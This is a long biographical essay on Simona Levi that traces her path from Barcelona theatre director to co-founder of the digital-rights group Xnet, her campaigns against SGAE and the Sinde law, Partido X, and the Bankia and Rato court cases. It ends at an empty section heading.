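# Simona Levi: from theatre director to founder of Xnet

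## How did a theatre director come to work on copyright and the internet?

Simona Levi, born in Turin in 1966, is a theatre director and political campaigner who has lived in Barcelona since 1990. Outside the theatre, she is best known for co-founding Xnet, a Barcelona group that campaigns for digital rights, and for helping to organise the citizens' lawsuit against the banker Rodrigo Rato, a former head of the International Monetary Fund. Before co-founding Xnet in 2008, when she was past forty, she worked in theatre.

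But Levi says politics came before theatre. In *A 24/7 activist, whose campaigning instincts come from the arts*, a profile by Liberties, the European civil-liberties network to which Xnet belongs, she recalled first encountering theatre when her mother was writing an activist play for children. She said she took it up "more as a tool to do activism than the other way around".

### A theatre in a former dairy

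Levi trained as a dancer and actress. The Nation's *These Spanish Activists Have Taken Punishing Bankers Into Their Own Hands*, a magazine profile, names Turin's School of Dance and the Paris school of Jacques Lecoq, who taught acting through movement, mime and masks. SOMIM's *Conservas*, an entry in an online archive of the Mimos mime festival in Périgueux, also lists the Polish director Jerzy Grotowski as one of her teachers. The other details of her early career come from *Simona Levi*, a biography by her own group, Xnet. She spent five years in Paris, one in Lucerne as a movement director, one in Manchester as an actress and two in Amsterdam, where she also wrote her first pieces. She began directing in 1989, with a Lucerne company called Ecco Rondo. She also took part in squats that artists ran as working spaces in Paris, Lucerne and Amsterdam.

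Levi opened a small theatre called Conservas ("preserves") in a former dairy in the Raval, an inner-city quarter of Barcelona. Xnet dates the opening to 1993, but SOMIM gives 1994, as does *InnMotion 2005* (2005), a festival programme from CCCB, the city's centre for contemporary culture. Xnet describes the theatre's method as self-production, in which local artists made and staged their own new work in short seasons and Levi looked to the audience for support and a share of the responsibility. Audiences soon grew too large for the room, and in 1999 the Mercat de les Flors, a much larger Barcelona theatre, commissioned a season from her. This account of the venue's success comes largely from Levi's side, since even the passage on Conservas in the CCCB programme is signed by her.

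In *Realidades avanzadas. Un especulador, un vot*, a 2007 review in a Catalan journal, Xavier Padullés sorted the city's theatre into five circuits: official theatres, commercial houses, "alternative" venues, independent rooms and occupied buildings. He credited Conservas with starting the circuit of independent rooms, and thought it was hard to separate from the squats because people and know-how passed between the two. Padullés openly sided with the squatters, but his account helps to explain why a theatre director would soon be making plays with housing campaigners.

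### Two shows about women

Levi founded a company in 1999, also called Conservas. Its first production was *Femina Ex Machina*, which she co-directed with Dominique Grandmougin and performed in. SOMIM describes it as a 45-minute series of seven scenes mocking stereotypes of femininity, with a set of bizarre machines, some of which Levi helped to build. A reviewer for the British magazine Total Theatre called the first scene "probably the best opening sequence I have seen on stage ever". A woman lies naked centre stage with a lollipop, staring back at the audience. A second woman swings in on a very low swing and keeps hitting her with a shoe until the audience grows restless. The woman on the floor then pulls out a gun and shoots her. Later scenes included a mock-scientific study of the "woman in love" and a woman whose private supply of tears runs out. The reviewer thought some scenes worked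 better than others but could still have watched for hours.

The show won a critics' prize and an "applause" prize from FAD, a Barcelona arts and design association. It also travelled to Norway, where it premiered on 15 September 2000, according to *Simona Levi*, an entry in the Norwegian performing-arts database Sceneweb. The Mimos archive holds a recording from 2001.

The second production, *7 Dust, Non Lavoreremo Mai Show* (the Italian means "we will never work"), was a cabaret. Part of the audience sat at tables on the stage while waiters bustled among them, and the performers mixed mime, dance, short texts and video for an hour, according to SOMIM's *7 Dust Show*. The date is uncertain. Conservas' *Biography*, whose text the company copied from Wikipedia, puts the premiere at the Mercat de les Flors in 2003; Xnet gives 2002, and Four Days' *Conservas* (2008), a page from a Prague theatre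 festival, gives both 2001 and 2002. Levi told Liberties that both early shows were about the rights of women, though in the Mimos description of the second, that subject is hard to make out behind the comedy, sex and violence.

### InnMotion and the housing campaigns

Levi meanwhile directed InnMotion, a festival of performance and visual art held at the CCCB as part of the Grec, Barcelona's summer arts festival. Short biographies disagree about when it began. Four Days gives 1999 and CCCB's *Simona Levi* gives 2000, but the festival's 2005 programme lists 2001 as the first edition and 2005 as the third. CDMAE's *In Motion (Visions i altres coses per picar...)* (2002), a catalogue record from a Barcelona performing-arts archive, documents the second edition. The 2007 and 2009 editions bring the total to five, which matches Xnet's count.

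Levi's 2005 programme featured 18 companies over five days, alongside installations, street interventions and workshops. A tour bus took passengers along "the route of anarchism", and the American collective Critical Art Ensemble gave a talk on art and discipline. An Italian group, Candida TV, presented an "open-code soap opera", a reference to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Levi's programme therefore already included ideas about free copying a year before her quarrel with a bank.

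Housing was the more urgent subject. Prices in Barcelona had risen far beyond what many residents could afford, and campaigners accused landlords of harassing long-standing tenants to drive them out, which Spanish speakers call by the English word "mobbing". Xnet says that Levi was active in VdeVivienda, a housing movement, and in campaigns over the use of public space, but doesn't say what she did in them. A firmer link is the Workshop against Real-Estate and Urban-Planning Violence (Taller contra la Violencia Inmobiliaria y Urbanística). In 2006 the group published a book on the subject, *El cielo está enladrillado*, with a notice at the front inviting readers to reproduce it, provided they credited the work and made no money from it. Later that year, members of the group presented a video to the press, and Levi's next play grew out of it.

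### The video that La Caixa had removed

The video went up on YouTube in October 2006 as *Realidades avanzadas* ("advanced realities"). Padullés described it as a fiction that included real hidden-camera footage. It depicted a web of estate agents and lenders who forced people out of their homes with the complicity of public authorities. According to Conservas, some of the footage came from the city council's own anti-mobbing office. The video drew more than 8,000 views in two days and ranked among the most-watched videos in Spain. A few days later the housing group showed it at a press conference, and heavy coverage followed. Soon afterwards, Padullés wrote, YouTube took it down at the request of La Caixa, the Catalan savings bank.

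Accounts differ on what was removed. The Liberties profile says La Caixa had the *play*, which dates from 2007, taken off YouTube. Padullés, writing about performances in March 2007, put the video first, then its removal, then the show. Four Days gave the same order in 2008 and placed the video a few days before an election, which fits October 2006, since Catalonia voted on 1 November. *Conservas*, from the Ljubljana festival City of Women, also says the bank's intervention inspired the company to develop the stage project. None of these three mentions a recording of the play. The video and the play had the same title, which probably explains the mix-up, and the earlier accounts deserve more trust than an interview given many years later.

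The bank's legal grounds are less certain than the order of events. All three accounts blame pressure from a bank or financial group, but none mentions copyright. Levi and the biography on the Conservas site say that La Caixa alleged copyright infringement because the video included an image of one of its branches.

If that is right, it is easy to see why Levi called the removal censorship. She told Liberties that everything in the production was original, including the score. The bank was also one of the film's targets. On her reading, La Caixa used copyright as a quick way to get rid of criticism, not to regain control of a creative work. Her complaint was about how easily a powerful company could use intellectual-property rules against its critics. It was narrower than a charge of state censorship, to which one could object that a private website had dropped the video after a complaint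 and that the story had already reached the newspapers. Padullés and City of Women also wrote of censorship.

### "One speculator, one vote"

Levi directed the stage version of *Realidades avanzadas* with Marc Sempere and performed in it. They presented it at the University of Barcelona from 28 to 30 March 2007, and it returned that July in the InnMotion programme, according to Barcelona City Council's *Inn Motion*.

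In Padullés's account of the show, the audience play citizens whom the authorities have summoned to make crucial decisions after thousands of hostile demonstrators took over the city. Staff photograph them at the door for identification and give each of them four coloured voting cards. Two officials open the meeting, screen a video report on the causes of the revolt and give the audience a questionnaire on housing. They then see hidden-camera cases of tenants under pressure and an attack on the city's new rules of conduct in public space, which the company presented as class prejudice. The spectators vote throughout, but at the end they learn that their votes had no effect, which is the show's joke about official "participation".

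The show's last target was copyright, specifically SGAE, Spain's largest collecting society, which gathers royalties for authors and composers. The performers focused on its voting rules. They said that only the tenth of members who brought in the most money could vote, so a body that spoke for all authors was accountable to only a few. This explains the show's subtitle, "one speculator, one vote", which applied to the royalty business as well as the property market. The credits list David Bravo, a lawyer known for his work on copyright, among the show's legal advisers.

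Padullés reviewed the piece sympathetically and said he shared its politics. He placed it in the tradition of Erwin Piscator, the German director who used documents and film for political agitation on stage, and admired its clarity and the acting of the two officials. His main reservation was that it was not forceful enough, and he would have preferred sarcasm to Levi and Sempere's irony.

Levi and Sempere also gave the work away on a disc of its texts, videos, music and images, which spectators could take home. The company's notice, *Advanced Realities/Conservas (performance)*, called the show "so copyleft, you can take it home with you". A copyleft licence lets anyone copy and adapt a work so long as they pass on the same freedom. Unlike in the YouTube affair, nobody could recall the work once a spectator had taken a disc home.

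In October 2008 the company took the show to Prague and Ljubljana, and Four Days reported that it consulted local lawyers and authorities beforehand to adapt the show to each place. By then the theme had widened from housing to ownership in general. City of Women's *Advanced Realities* (2008) announced an action against "the tyranny of ownership" and listed space, home, language and knowledge as things people could no longer take for granted. The following year, CCCB's *InnMotion 2009* (2009), a programme Levi directed, linked housing to knowledge by describing artists as the principal agents, "more or less voluntarily", of two kinds of looting. Artists move into a run-down quarter and make it fashionable, which raises prices beyond what its residents can afford, and the culture industry invokes artists' name when it restricts access to knowledge as "intellectual property".

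This makes the removal of the video an important step in Levi's path, but not the only one. The open-code soap opera and the housing group's freely copyable book both came before it. The Liberties profile traces her work to the injustice of the removal, after which she set out to learn everything she could about copyright and the internet and found that others had had the same trouble. Levi said that a Spanish movement for free culture, meaning works that people may lawfully copy and share, was under way by 2004 or 2005, but that the men who ran it kept her and other women out. That exclusion was her other reason for starting her own group, EXGAE, which she and her colleagues founded in 2008.

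### What theatre can do

Levi kept working in theatre after she turned to the internet. *Positive passion for changing our reality*, a 2017 interview in Barcelona City Council's magazine, followed her play *Hazte banquero*, about the Bankia scandal. "My trade is making theatre and that's the tool I use," she said in the interview. She estimated that ten or fifteen performances had achieved half the impact of seven years of work and protest. She also insisted on humour because she believed gloom only weakens people who want to change something.

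Speaking later to Liberties, she sounded much less sure. She said theatregoers were "a very specific audience" and no longer thought theatre very useful for real transformation. She kept the craft, a way to "reach the guts and the brain at the same time", and now applies it to campaigns. The audience figures give her doubt some support. Xnet puts the audience for *Hazte banquero* at 10,000 people over its run in 2016 and 2017, while the housing video had drawn more than 8,000 views in its first two days.

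## What did EXGAE and Xnet do in the free-culture and 15M movements?

EXGAE set out to fight Spain's copyright collecting societies, above all SGAE. Such societies exist because songwriters can't collect payment from every bar, radio station and concert hall that uses their songs. A society charges these users, deducts its costs and divides the rest among its members. SGAE, a private body that billed bars for background music, said it represented more than 98,000 artists in 2010.

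SGAE also drew income from a levy on private copying. Spanish law let people copy music and films for their own use. To compensate authors, it charged the makers and importers of blank discs and players a fee, which they passed on to buyers. A government order of June 2008 set the fee at 17 cents for a blank CD and €1.10 for a mobile phone that played music. Buyers paid even if they copied no music, as when a law firm bought discs to store its files.

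SGAE answered that the levy paid authors for their work. In its leaflet *Copia privada* (2010), SGAE called the levy an author's right that had taken much time and effort to establish. It accused parts of the press of inventing charges on equipment that carried none and of wildly exaggerating the cost to an average family.

### Legal advice on Tuesday evenings

EXGAE opened on 14 May 2008 at Levi's theatre, Conservas. Levi announced it the day before on nettime, a mailing list about internet culture, in *Liberating from Cultural Industry_New tools* (simona.conservas.innmotion, 2008). She said that 24 associations and individuals were behind the project, that it had almost 8,000 endorsements, and that nearly 200 people had already written in for advice. Lawyers would see anyone for €10 on Tuesdays from seven to eight in the evening. The website offered model contracts and template letters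 for refusing the levy.

The profile by Liberties describes the group as a platform for women and other less prominent people. Levi is the only source for the claim that men had shut her out of the existing movement, but the movement itself is well documented. Mayo Fuster Morell, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, found in *Més enllà d'Internet com a eina "martell"* (2012) that the levy was the first big issue to unite Spain's free-culture networks, during the 2004 to 2008 parliament. The Nation says instead that Levi founded the group in response to the economic crisis, but the launch announcement doesn't support this, since it is entirely about copyright and collecting societies.

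EXGAE advised artists and businesses. Artists wanted to know how to publish their work without handing it to a collecting society, often under a Creative Commons licence, a standard text with which authors allow copying on conditions they choose. Shops, bars and other businesses wanted to know what they owed SGAE, and some came because SGAE was suing them. EXGAE pointed shopkeepers to music they could play without paying SGAE because its authors had licensed it for commercial use. By about 2011 the group, then calling itself La-EX, said it advised more than 1,400 people a year and had 10,000 visitors a month to its website. It also said it tried to keep two people on part-time pay but didn't always manage to.

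### SGAE's fax

The name EXGAE sounds like "ex-SGAE", and in Spanish it is pronounced almost like SGAE. On 2 August 2010, SGAE's lawyers sent the group a certified fax with a seven-day deadline. Catherine Saez, a reporter for Intellectual Property Watch, set out both sides that September in *Spanish Collecting Society Targets Group Proposing Alternative Royalty System* (Saez, 2010). She quoted EXGAE's complaint that SGAE wanted it to vanish "from the face of the earth". In its own press release, SGAE made the narrower demand that EXGAE stop using the name, withdraw any product or service that carried it and give up the address exgae.net, alleging trademark infringement, unfair competition and damage to SGAE's reputation.

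Levi replied that EXGAE could hardly be competing unfairly, because it managed nobody's royalties. She also told Saez that the group accepted copyright and royalties but objected to how the societies shared out the money, which she thought favoured well-known artists. This was milder than her language two years earlier, when the launch announcement promised to help people "finally put an end to these entities". The two positions are compatible, since one can want both authors paid and SGAE gone, but SGAE had some reason to regard the group as an enemy.

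SGAE had a plausible case against EXGAE's name, and EXGAE chose not to fight it in court. In its notice of 29 November, Xnet (2010) reasoned that a lawsuit could last for years and that winning would only let it keep the name it already had. It announced that EXGAE would change its name and that, in return, SGAE would drop the threat and hold talks in spring 2011 on free licences for members and non-members. Press reports at the time gave the new name as La EX, but the copy of the notice now on the group's site gives it as Xnet, the name the group kept.

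### The oXcars and the charter

Levi brought her theatre experience to the campaign through the oXcars, a mock awards ceremony that she directed from 2008 to 2013. It filled the Sala Apolo, a Barcelona music hall, each October. The group billed the oXcars as the first non-competitive awards in the history of culture because it believed competition distorts what culture is. Artists who shared their work freely received symbolic mentions in categories such as Future Markets and Great Leftovers of Spanish Culture. Levi described the show to Saez as a four-hour marathon. La-EX stressed that everyone who worked on it was paid, which mattered because free culture was usually accused of expecting artists to work for nothing.

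The first oXcars also launched a book, *Los piratas son los padres* ("the pirates are the parents"), with texts of up to 400 words each by some fifty contributors. The title plays on Spanish children's eventual discovery that the Three Kings who bring their Christmas presents are their parents.

From 2009 the group and others also organised a more serious event, an annual conference called the Free Culture Forum. According to Fuster Morell, 200 organisations from several continents drafted and signed a Charter for Innovation, Creativity and Access to Knowledge at the first one. She ranks the forum among the most important free-culture meetings in Europe. Her survey covered 145 free-culture initiatives in Catalonia, including EXGAE. More than half worked mainly by building things, such as free software or the Catalan Wikipedia, while lobbying and protest, EXGAE's speciality, were less common.

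In 2010 Levi took the charter to the Spanish parliament, where a subcommittee was considering reform of intellectual-property law. She called mainly for abolishing the levy and reforming the collecting societies, which she accused of obstructing both the spread of knowledge and authors' livelihoods. In March of that year, when the European Union's culture ministers met in Barcelona, the group held a counter-summit called D'Evolution. It broadcast and commented on the official proceedings while the comedian Leo Bassi, dressed as a clown, tried to give the ministers a giant inflatable duck. La-EX claimed that more than 150,000 people followed the event.

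### The levy, SGAE's leadership and the Sinde law

The levy's first serious setback was a court ruling in October 2010. SGAE had sued Padawan, which sold blank discs and players, for unpaid fees, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain could not charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment that businesses bought for purposes other than private copying. In December 2011 a new conservative government abolished the levy and paid authors from the state budget instead. The same court rejected this in 2016 because companies were still contributing through their taxes, and in 2017 Spain brought back a levy on devices, with exemptions for businesses and public bodies. The abolition Levi had demanded therefore lasted less than six years, but the objection to charging people who never copied anything had a lasting influence on the rules.

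Xnet also claims some credit for the fall of SGAE's leadership. Police searched the society's headquarters on 1 July 2011 over suspected diversion of funds, and its chairman resigned within two weeks. The investigation had begun with a complaint from other groups in 2007, before EXGAE existed. Distrust of the societies also extended beyond activists. In August 2008 the Spanish cabinet ordered a review of the whole system, which its evaluation agency, AEVAL, published as *Evaluación del Sistema de Gestión Colectiva de los Derechos de Propiedad Intelectual* (2009). EXGAE's ridicule and legal clinics probably helped make SGAE unpopular, a real contribution but a much smaller one than bringing down its leaders.

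The biggest fight of those years was over the "Sinde law", named after the culture minister, Ángeles González-Sinde. This section of a broader economic bill proposed letting an administrative body shut down websites offering pirated works without first going to a judge. SGAE and the record companies blamed file-sharing for their falling income. Opponents replied that only courts should decide what people may publish. In December 2009 a manifesto against the plan gathered more than 240,000 supporters on Facebook in under 24 hours, and the next month Levi helped found Red Sostenible ("sustainable network"), a coalition to fight the bill.

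Congress rejected the measure in December 2010, shortly after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables showing that the United States was pressing Spain to adopt it. The major parties then revived it, gave judges a larger role, and passed it in February 2011. The next government issued the rules for applying it on the day it scrapped the levy, and parliament toughened the law in 2014. The campaigners had failed to stop the law, and they also had less support on the street than online. Fuster Morell reports that about 200 people came to a protest called by the hacker collective Anonymous at the Goya film awards in 2011.

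### From downloads to the squares

Days after the vote, the defeat led the internet lawyer Carlos Sánchez Almeida and others in the movement to start No Les Votes ("don't vote for them"), which asked Spaniards to reject every party that had backed the law. The anthropologist John Postill sees this as the breaking point between internet activists and the political class. In *Freedom Technologists and the Future of Global Justice* (2016), he describes how No Les Votes joined Anonymous, a youth group and a new platform called Democracia Real Ya ("real democracy now") in calling for demonstrations on 15 May 2011.

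Spain was then in a deep slump, with youth unemployment above 45 per cent. Tens of thousands of people marched in more than 60 cities under the slogan "We are not commodities in the hands of politicians and bankers". That night a few dozen stayed in Madrid's Puerta del Sol. Within a week nearly 30,000 had filled the square, and camps had spread across the country. The movement became known as 15M, and its participants as the Indignados. In a poll that June, 81 per cent of Spaniards thought the protesters were right.

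In *The Free Culture and 15M movements in Spain*, Fuster Morell examined how much free culture influenced 15M. She had been interviewing free-culture activists since December 2010, before the protests began. She found that experienced people moved from free culture into 15M, and that 15M adopted a similar way of organising. No Les Votes had offered a common banner that anybody could take up and pass on, rather than assembling a coalition of organisations with representatives, and it had tried to get into the news by first becoming a leading topic on Twitter. The organisers of 15M did the same. Free culture had far less influence on 15M's demands, and Fuster Morell found little about copyright or technology in the movement's documents.

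Her account is also compatible with other origins for 15M. The housing movement, in which Levi had been active, had already shown how to mobilise people without the vocabulary of the traditional left. Campaigners against evictions and cuts brought their own networks to the squares, and veterans of the anti-globalisation protests brought experience of running assemblies.

The evidence for Xnet's own part is more modest. On 8 May 2011, a week before the march, organisers presented it at Conservas. Some of them were new to political protest, according to Fuster Morell's field notes. Postill goes further, identifying the people who later created Partido X as the Barcelona activists behind Democracia Real Ya. That would place Levi's circle among the organisers in one city, but it doesn't show that Xnet started the movement, whose first camp was in Madrid. Both scholars also came to 15M by studying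 internet activists, so their work probably emphasises that strand more than others.

Xnet taught what it had learned from the experience. Actipedia's *The technopolitical struggle for free culture* describes its "Radical Community Manager" seminars, intensive courses in using social networks to organise and amplify protest. Levi also edited *Cultura libre digital*, a basic guide to defending free culture, and co-wrote *Tecnopolítica, internet y r-evoluciones*, which argued that digital networks were central to 15M. The Barcelona publisher Icaria published both books in 2012.

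### Partido X

Levi and other activists founded Partido X in December 2012 and launched it publicly the following month. Its programme, "Democracy, period", was almost entirely about procedure. The party called for open public accounts, "wikilegislation", which would let citizens help draft and amend laws, and a "permanent vote", meaning regular referendums on important questions between elections. The model was free software, to which anyone can propose corrections. However, few people have time to amend bills, and those who do may be no more representative than elected politicians.

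At first the founders withheld their names, and critics asked how a party that demanded transparency from others could hide its own leaders. The organisers answered that they wanted people to judge the proposals before the personalities. They came forward in October 2013. For the European election of May 2014, however, the party chose a well-known figure to head its list, Hervé Falciani, the former HSBC employee who had leaked data on the bank's Swiss accounts, with Levi in second place.

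The list won about 100,000 votes, roughly 0.6 per cent, and no seats. Podemos, a left-wing party founded only months before and also rooted in 15M, took 8 per cent and five seats. Postill attributes the gap largely to television. Podemos had Pablo Iglesias, who excelled in televised political debates, while Partido X relied on social media and refused to build itself around a charismatic leader.

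Partido X presented itself as a "methodology" that others could copy if they gave credit, and Podemos's leaders announced that they would borrow some of its methods. Partido X's anti-corruption mailbox received thousands of emails from inside Caja Madrid in 2013, and the party ceased activity in 2015.

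## Did Levi's group put Rodrigo Rato in prison?

Rodrigo Rato went to prison in October 2018 for misusing company credit cards. Levi's group had helped to expose the cards, but its original case against him concerned the stock-market flotation of the bank he chaired, and the court acquitted him in that case. The two cases are easy to confuse because the same judge investigated both, and 14 of the defendants in the flotation trial already had convictions over the cards.

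Rato was Spain's economy minister from 1996 to 2004 and then headed the IMF until 2007. In 2010 he took over Caja Madrid, a savings bank that merged with six others that year to form Bankia. The new bank listed on the stock exchange in July 2011. Large investors showed little interest, so Bankia sold most of the shares to small savers. According to the BBC's *How Spanish activists landed ex-IMF head Rodrigo Rato in court*, Bankia first reported an operating profit of €305 million for 2011, but an audit in May 2012 found a loss of €3 billion. Rato resigned that month, the state put in about €22 billion, and the small investors' shares became worthless.

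### The complaint over the flotation

Spanish law lets any citizen bring a criminal complaint, even one who has lost nothing. If a judge admits the complaint, the judge investigates it, and the complainants can take part as accusers alongside the public prosecutor. Victims may also join the case on their own account and claim their money back. 15MpaRato acted for victims who had bought Bankia's shares or other investments.

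Levi and others announced the group in Barcelona's Plaça de Catalunya in mid-May 2012, on the first anniversary of the 15M protests. In the BBC's account, the idea came from someone at a meeting who asked, "Why don't we have Rato sent to prison in five years' time?" Levi said they chose Rato as the symbol of a "revolving doors" culture, in which people move between public office and banking. They therefore decided whom to accuse before they had much evidence, which is a risky way to start a criminal case, although a judge would still have to find grounds for it.

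The group asked the public for documents. Xnet says it expected to need a year to gather evidence but had enough in two weeks. On 5 June the group asked for €15,000 online to pay for the lawsuit, and it raised 130 per cent of that in 24 hours. It filed the complaint on 14 June on behalf of 16 investors, according to Xnet, or 15, according to The Nation. The number later grew to 44.

By then a small political party, UPyD, had filed its own complaint, on 11 June. It had announced the complaint two days after the online appeal. Xnet accuses the party of rushing to beat 15MpaRato to the court. The dates fit, but a bank failure on this scale was reason enough for a political party to file a complaint.

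Fernando Andreu, an investigating judge at the National Court (Audiencia Nacional), opened the case on 4 July. The BBC credits both complaints, but the Audiencia Nacional's *Sentencia 13/2020* (2020), the eventual judgment on the flotation, traces the case to UPyD's complaint alone. The Nation describes the party's suit as a sequel to 15MpaRato's, but the party's arrived first. The investigation would almost certainly have gone ahead without Levi's group.

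Xnet says the group's complaint introduced article 282 bis of the penal code into the case. The article punishes company directors who deceive investors with false information. UPyD's complaint listed fraud, misappropriation, false accounts, disloyal management and price manipulation, but not that article. Article 282 bis later became one of the two main charges at the trial, along with false accounting. This supports Xnet's claim that it spotted an important charge early, though the prosecutor might have found it anyway.

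The group also pressed Andreu to look at preferred shares, a complicated and risky investment that Caja Madrid and another of the merged banks had sold to ordinary savers for years. Bank employees leaked a sales guide marked on every page as not for customers to see. According to The Nation, some buyers could barely read and had signed with a fingerprint. In 2013 Andreu opened a separate line of inquiry into these sales. Xnet says that 15MpaRato's requests produced important evidence, a report in which the stock-market regulator found that the banks had broken securities law. The law firm Jausas was pursuing the same issue for other customers.

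### Why the court acquitted everyone

Andreu sent the flotation case towards trial in May 2017 but cleared the regulators of criminal responsibility. La Marea (2017) reported that he thought it unreasonable to expect the stock-market regulator to check figures that an auditor had already endorsed. He added that the Bank of Spain had not opposed the flotation but had taken no part in "the fiction" of a solvent bank. Levi wanted the regulators held responsible too, but told The Nation that pursuing them would be expensive.

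At the trial, Rato cited the regulators in his defence, testifying that the central bank had known everything happening at Bankia, according to Spain in English's *Rodrigo Rato points finger at Bank of Spain*.

On 29 September 2020 the court acquitted all 34 defendants: 31 people, Bankia, its parent company BFA and the auditor, Deloitte. The judges gave several reasons:

- The Bank of Spain, the stock-market regulator, the state rescue fund and the European Banking Authority had all approved the flotation.
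- The prospectus gave investors enough information to judge the shares' value and warned them clearly of the risks.
- Its figures followed the accounting rules of the time, and the Bank of Spain had expressly authorised some of the choices behind them, even though these did not help to give a true picture of the bank.
- The accounts for 2011 had never been audited or approved by shareholders, so in law they were not yet annual accounts that anyone could falsify.
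- The accusers had described general attitudes and had not tied particular acts to particular defendants.

The first of these reasons is hard to reconcile with Andreu's earlier decision. He had spared the regulators because they relied on the bank and its auditor, while the trial court cleared the bank and its auditor partly because the regulators had approved. The Nation reported that two experts from the Bank of Spain had also told Andreu that the published figures were false. The last reason is harder to dismiss, because a criminal court can convict people only for what each of them did. The Supreme Court later upheld the acquittals.

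The Audiencia Nacional's judgment does not name 15MpaRato among the accusers. Published Spanish judgments replace the names of private people, so its investors may be in one of the groups listed there as one person "and others". The court agent who had filed UPyD's complaint represented the CIC, a confederation of bank workers' unions, at the trial. One of the CIC's lawyers was Andrés Herzog, a former leader of UPyD.

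### How small shareholders got their money back

Investors did much better in the civil courts, where they had to show that Bankia's information had been seriously misleading when they bought, but not that any particular director had committed a crime.

Two lawyers, Dídac Coll and Sergi Blanco, won an early case on 6 June 2014. Xnet describes it as the first in which a judge accepted that Bankia's accounts were false when it went public. 15MpaRato then set up a legal team with Coll and urged other shareholders to sue. It advertised a lawsuit against Bankia as the most profitable financial product on the market, since winners recovered their investment with 4 per cent interest.

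In early 2016 the Supreme Court ruled for two investors, and in February Bankia offered refunds to the rest. By late that year it had paid out about €1.2 billion, according to The Nation, which credits Levi and her network with getting the savers their money back. But Coll had won his case before 15MpaRato began working with him, so the group's main contribution was to publicise a method that already worked. Taxpayers bore much of the cost, because the state owned nearly two-thirds of Bankia.

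The 2020 acquittals did not contradict these rulings. The National Court said that people who had lost money could seek compensation in other courts.

### From an anonymous tip to the judge

The case that sent Rato to prison began with a leak to Partido X. According to *Periodismo de investigación política en nuevos medios* (Gaibar García, 2015), a study of Spanish investigative journalism, an anonymous source used the party's whistleblowing mailbox on 3 December 2013 to send its anti-corruption committee about 8,000 emails belonging to Miguel Blesa, Rato's predecessor at Caja Madrid. Partido X, Xnet and 15MpaRato, which shared members including Levi, analysed the emails and passed them to journalists.

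Most newsrooms that looked at the emails concentrated on other matters. Only the news website eldiario.es, the television channel La Sexta and the newspaper 20 Minutos focused on the credit cards. That December eldiario.es reported that Caja Madrid's directors had held off-the-books cards worth up to €50,000 a year. Bankia, by then under new management, began an internal inquiry. The law firm that examined the findings was lenient towards the cardholders, but on 26 June 2014 Bankia sent the report to the FROB, the state rescue fund that owned its shares. The FROB alerted the anti-corruption prosecutor on 4 July, and the prosecutor took the matter to Andreu.

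The list of cardholders became public on 2 October 2014. Eight days later, Andreu released seven spreadsheets with about 84,000 entries, giving the date, time, amount and shop for each purchase.

Xnet says that Bankia admitted it started its inquiry because of the Blesa emails, and cites an October 2014 article in the newspaper El Boletín. The admission is secondhand, but Gaibar García independently gives the same sequence, with the eldiario.es article as the immediate trigger. According to the prosecutor's indictment, Bankia's new management cancelled the cards in May 2012, but the bank did not report them to the FROB until two years later, after the leak, so publicity probably prompted the report.

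The BBC goes further and says the tip contained a complete list of the cardholders, including Rato, and claims about what they had bought. This is very unlikely, because openDemocracy's *Blesa's e-mails*, which Xnet wrote, dates the emails to 2000–2009, and Rato didn't receive his card until 2010. The Nation makes a similar mistake in attributing the details of Rato's spending to the emails. The leak revealed that the cards existed, but the full list of cardholders and their purchases came from the bank's records.

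### The mailbox

The mailbox outlasted the party, and Xnet took it over as BuzónX, later renaming it XnetLeaks. According to The Nation, people send it information through Tor, a network that hides their computer's address. Levi said about a tenth of the messages were worth pursuing. Those go to a second mailbox, where other members can read them without seeing who sent them. The group then hands them to journalists and lawyers.

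WikiLeaks inspired the system, but Xnet used it to put sources in touch with reporters and build court cases as well as to publish documents. Xnet later released papers about money that it says Caja Madrid's foundation channelled to foundations chosen by the main parties and a trade union. Levi's experience with the mailbox led to her work on an official one for Barcelona.

### How the cards worked

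Caja Madrid had given its directors expense cards since the late 1980s. The only pay the law allowed them was a fee for attending meetings, which the chairman at the time thought too low. *Sentencia núm. 438/2018* (2018), the judgment of the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) in the case, quotes the trial court's finding that the cards became a private allowance that required no receipts after Blesa became chairman in 1996. The trial court also found that some holders could withdraw cash and that several asked for a higher monthly limit around holidays.

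*Conclusiones provisionales*, the prosecutor's indictment, explains how the spending stayed hidden. A senior executive had the cards issued outside the usual procedure. The bank deducted no tax and booked part of the spending to an account meant for losses from fraud and mistakes. The cardholders included people from the main parties of left and right, the trade unions and the royal household.

The cardholders spent about €15.5 million between 1999 and 2012, according to the BBC. The indictment gives a lower figure, just over €12 million for 85 people, because it counts only from January 2003. Rato spent about €99,000, and the total under his chairmanship was €2.7 million. By October 2014 he had paid back almost all of his own spending, but none of what others had spent on cards he authorised.

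La Marea's *Rato* (2016) reported that Rato told the court he had inherited the system, that the cards were part of the directors' pay and that nothing had made him suspect an irregularity. The evidence against this was strong. The yearly statements that cardholders used for their tax returns included their meeting fees but not the card spending. According to the Fiscalía, Rato also carried the cards over to Bankia, although none of the other six savings banks had used them, and one executive turned down the card he offered.

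The National Court convicted all 65 defendants on 23 February 2017. It sentenced Rato to four and a half years, as the prosecutor had requested, and Blesa to six. Blesa died that July, before the appeal. The Supreme Court confirmed Rato's sentence on 3 October 2018 (Spain in English, *Court confirms jail term for Rodrigo Rato*, 2018), and he entered prison later that month. Most of the others avoided prison because Spanish courts usually suspend a first sentence of two years or less.

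### How much was the group's doing?

Xnet claims that the cards came to light "solely and exclusively" through organised citizens. Levi said much the same on La Sexta in answer to parties that wanted the credit. She had a point about the parties, since several of their representatives had held cards. But the claim leaves out much of what happened in the case.

The group helped cause Rato's conviction by giving the source a safe way to pass on the emails, recognising their value and getting them to reporters who used them. But the source took the greater risk, and journalists noticed a story about credit cards among thousands of emails on other subjects. By Xnet's account, another news site, InfoLibre, was also working on the emails, so they might have come out without the mailbox.

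After that, institutions built most of the case. Bankia compiled the evidence, the FROB reported it despite the lenient legal opinion, and the prosecutor drew up the charges. The accusers named in the Tribunal Supremo's judgment include the public prosecutor, the FROB and two union bodies, the CIC and the CGT, but not 15MpaRato.

The group tried to influence the investigation. In October 2014 it asked Andreu to question eight more cardholders as witnesses, because witnesses in Spain must tell the truth, while suspects may lie in their own defence. The request was clever but hard to reconcile with a suspect's right to silence. Xnet names three of the eight, all of whom later stood trial.

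Levi's group helped to start the case that put Rato in prison, and others proved it. The group did far more of the legal work in the flotation case, for which it prepared a complaint, raised money and found victims, but that case did not lead to a conviction.

### The play, the book and the press

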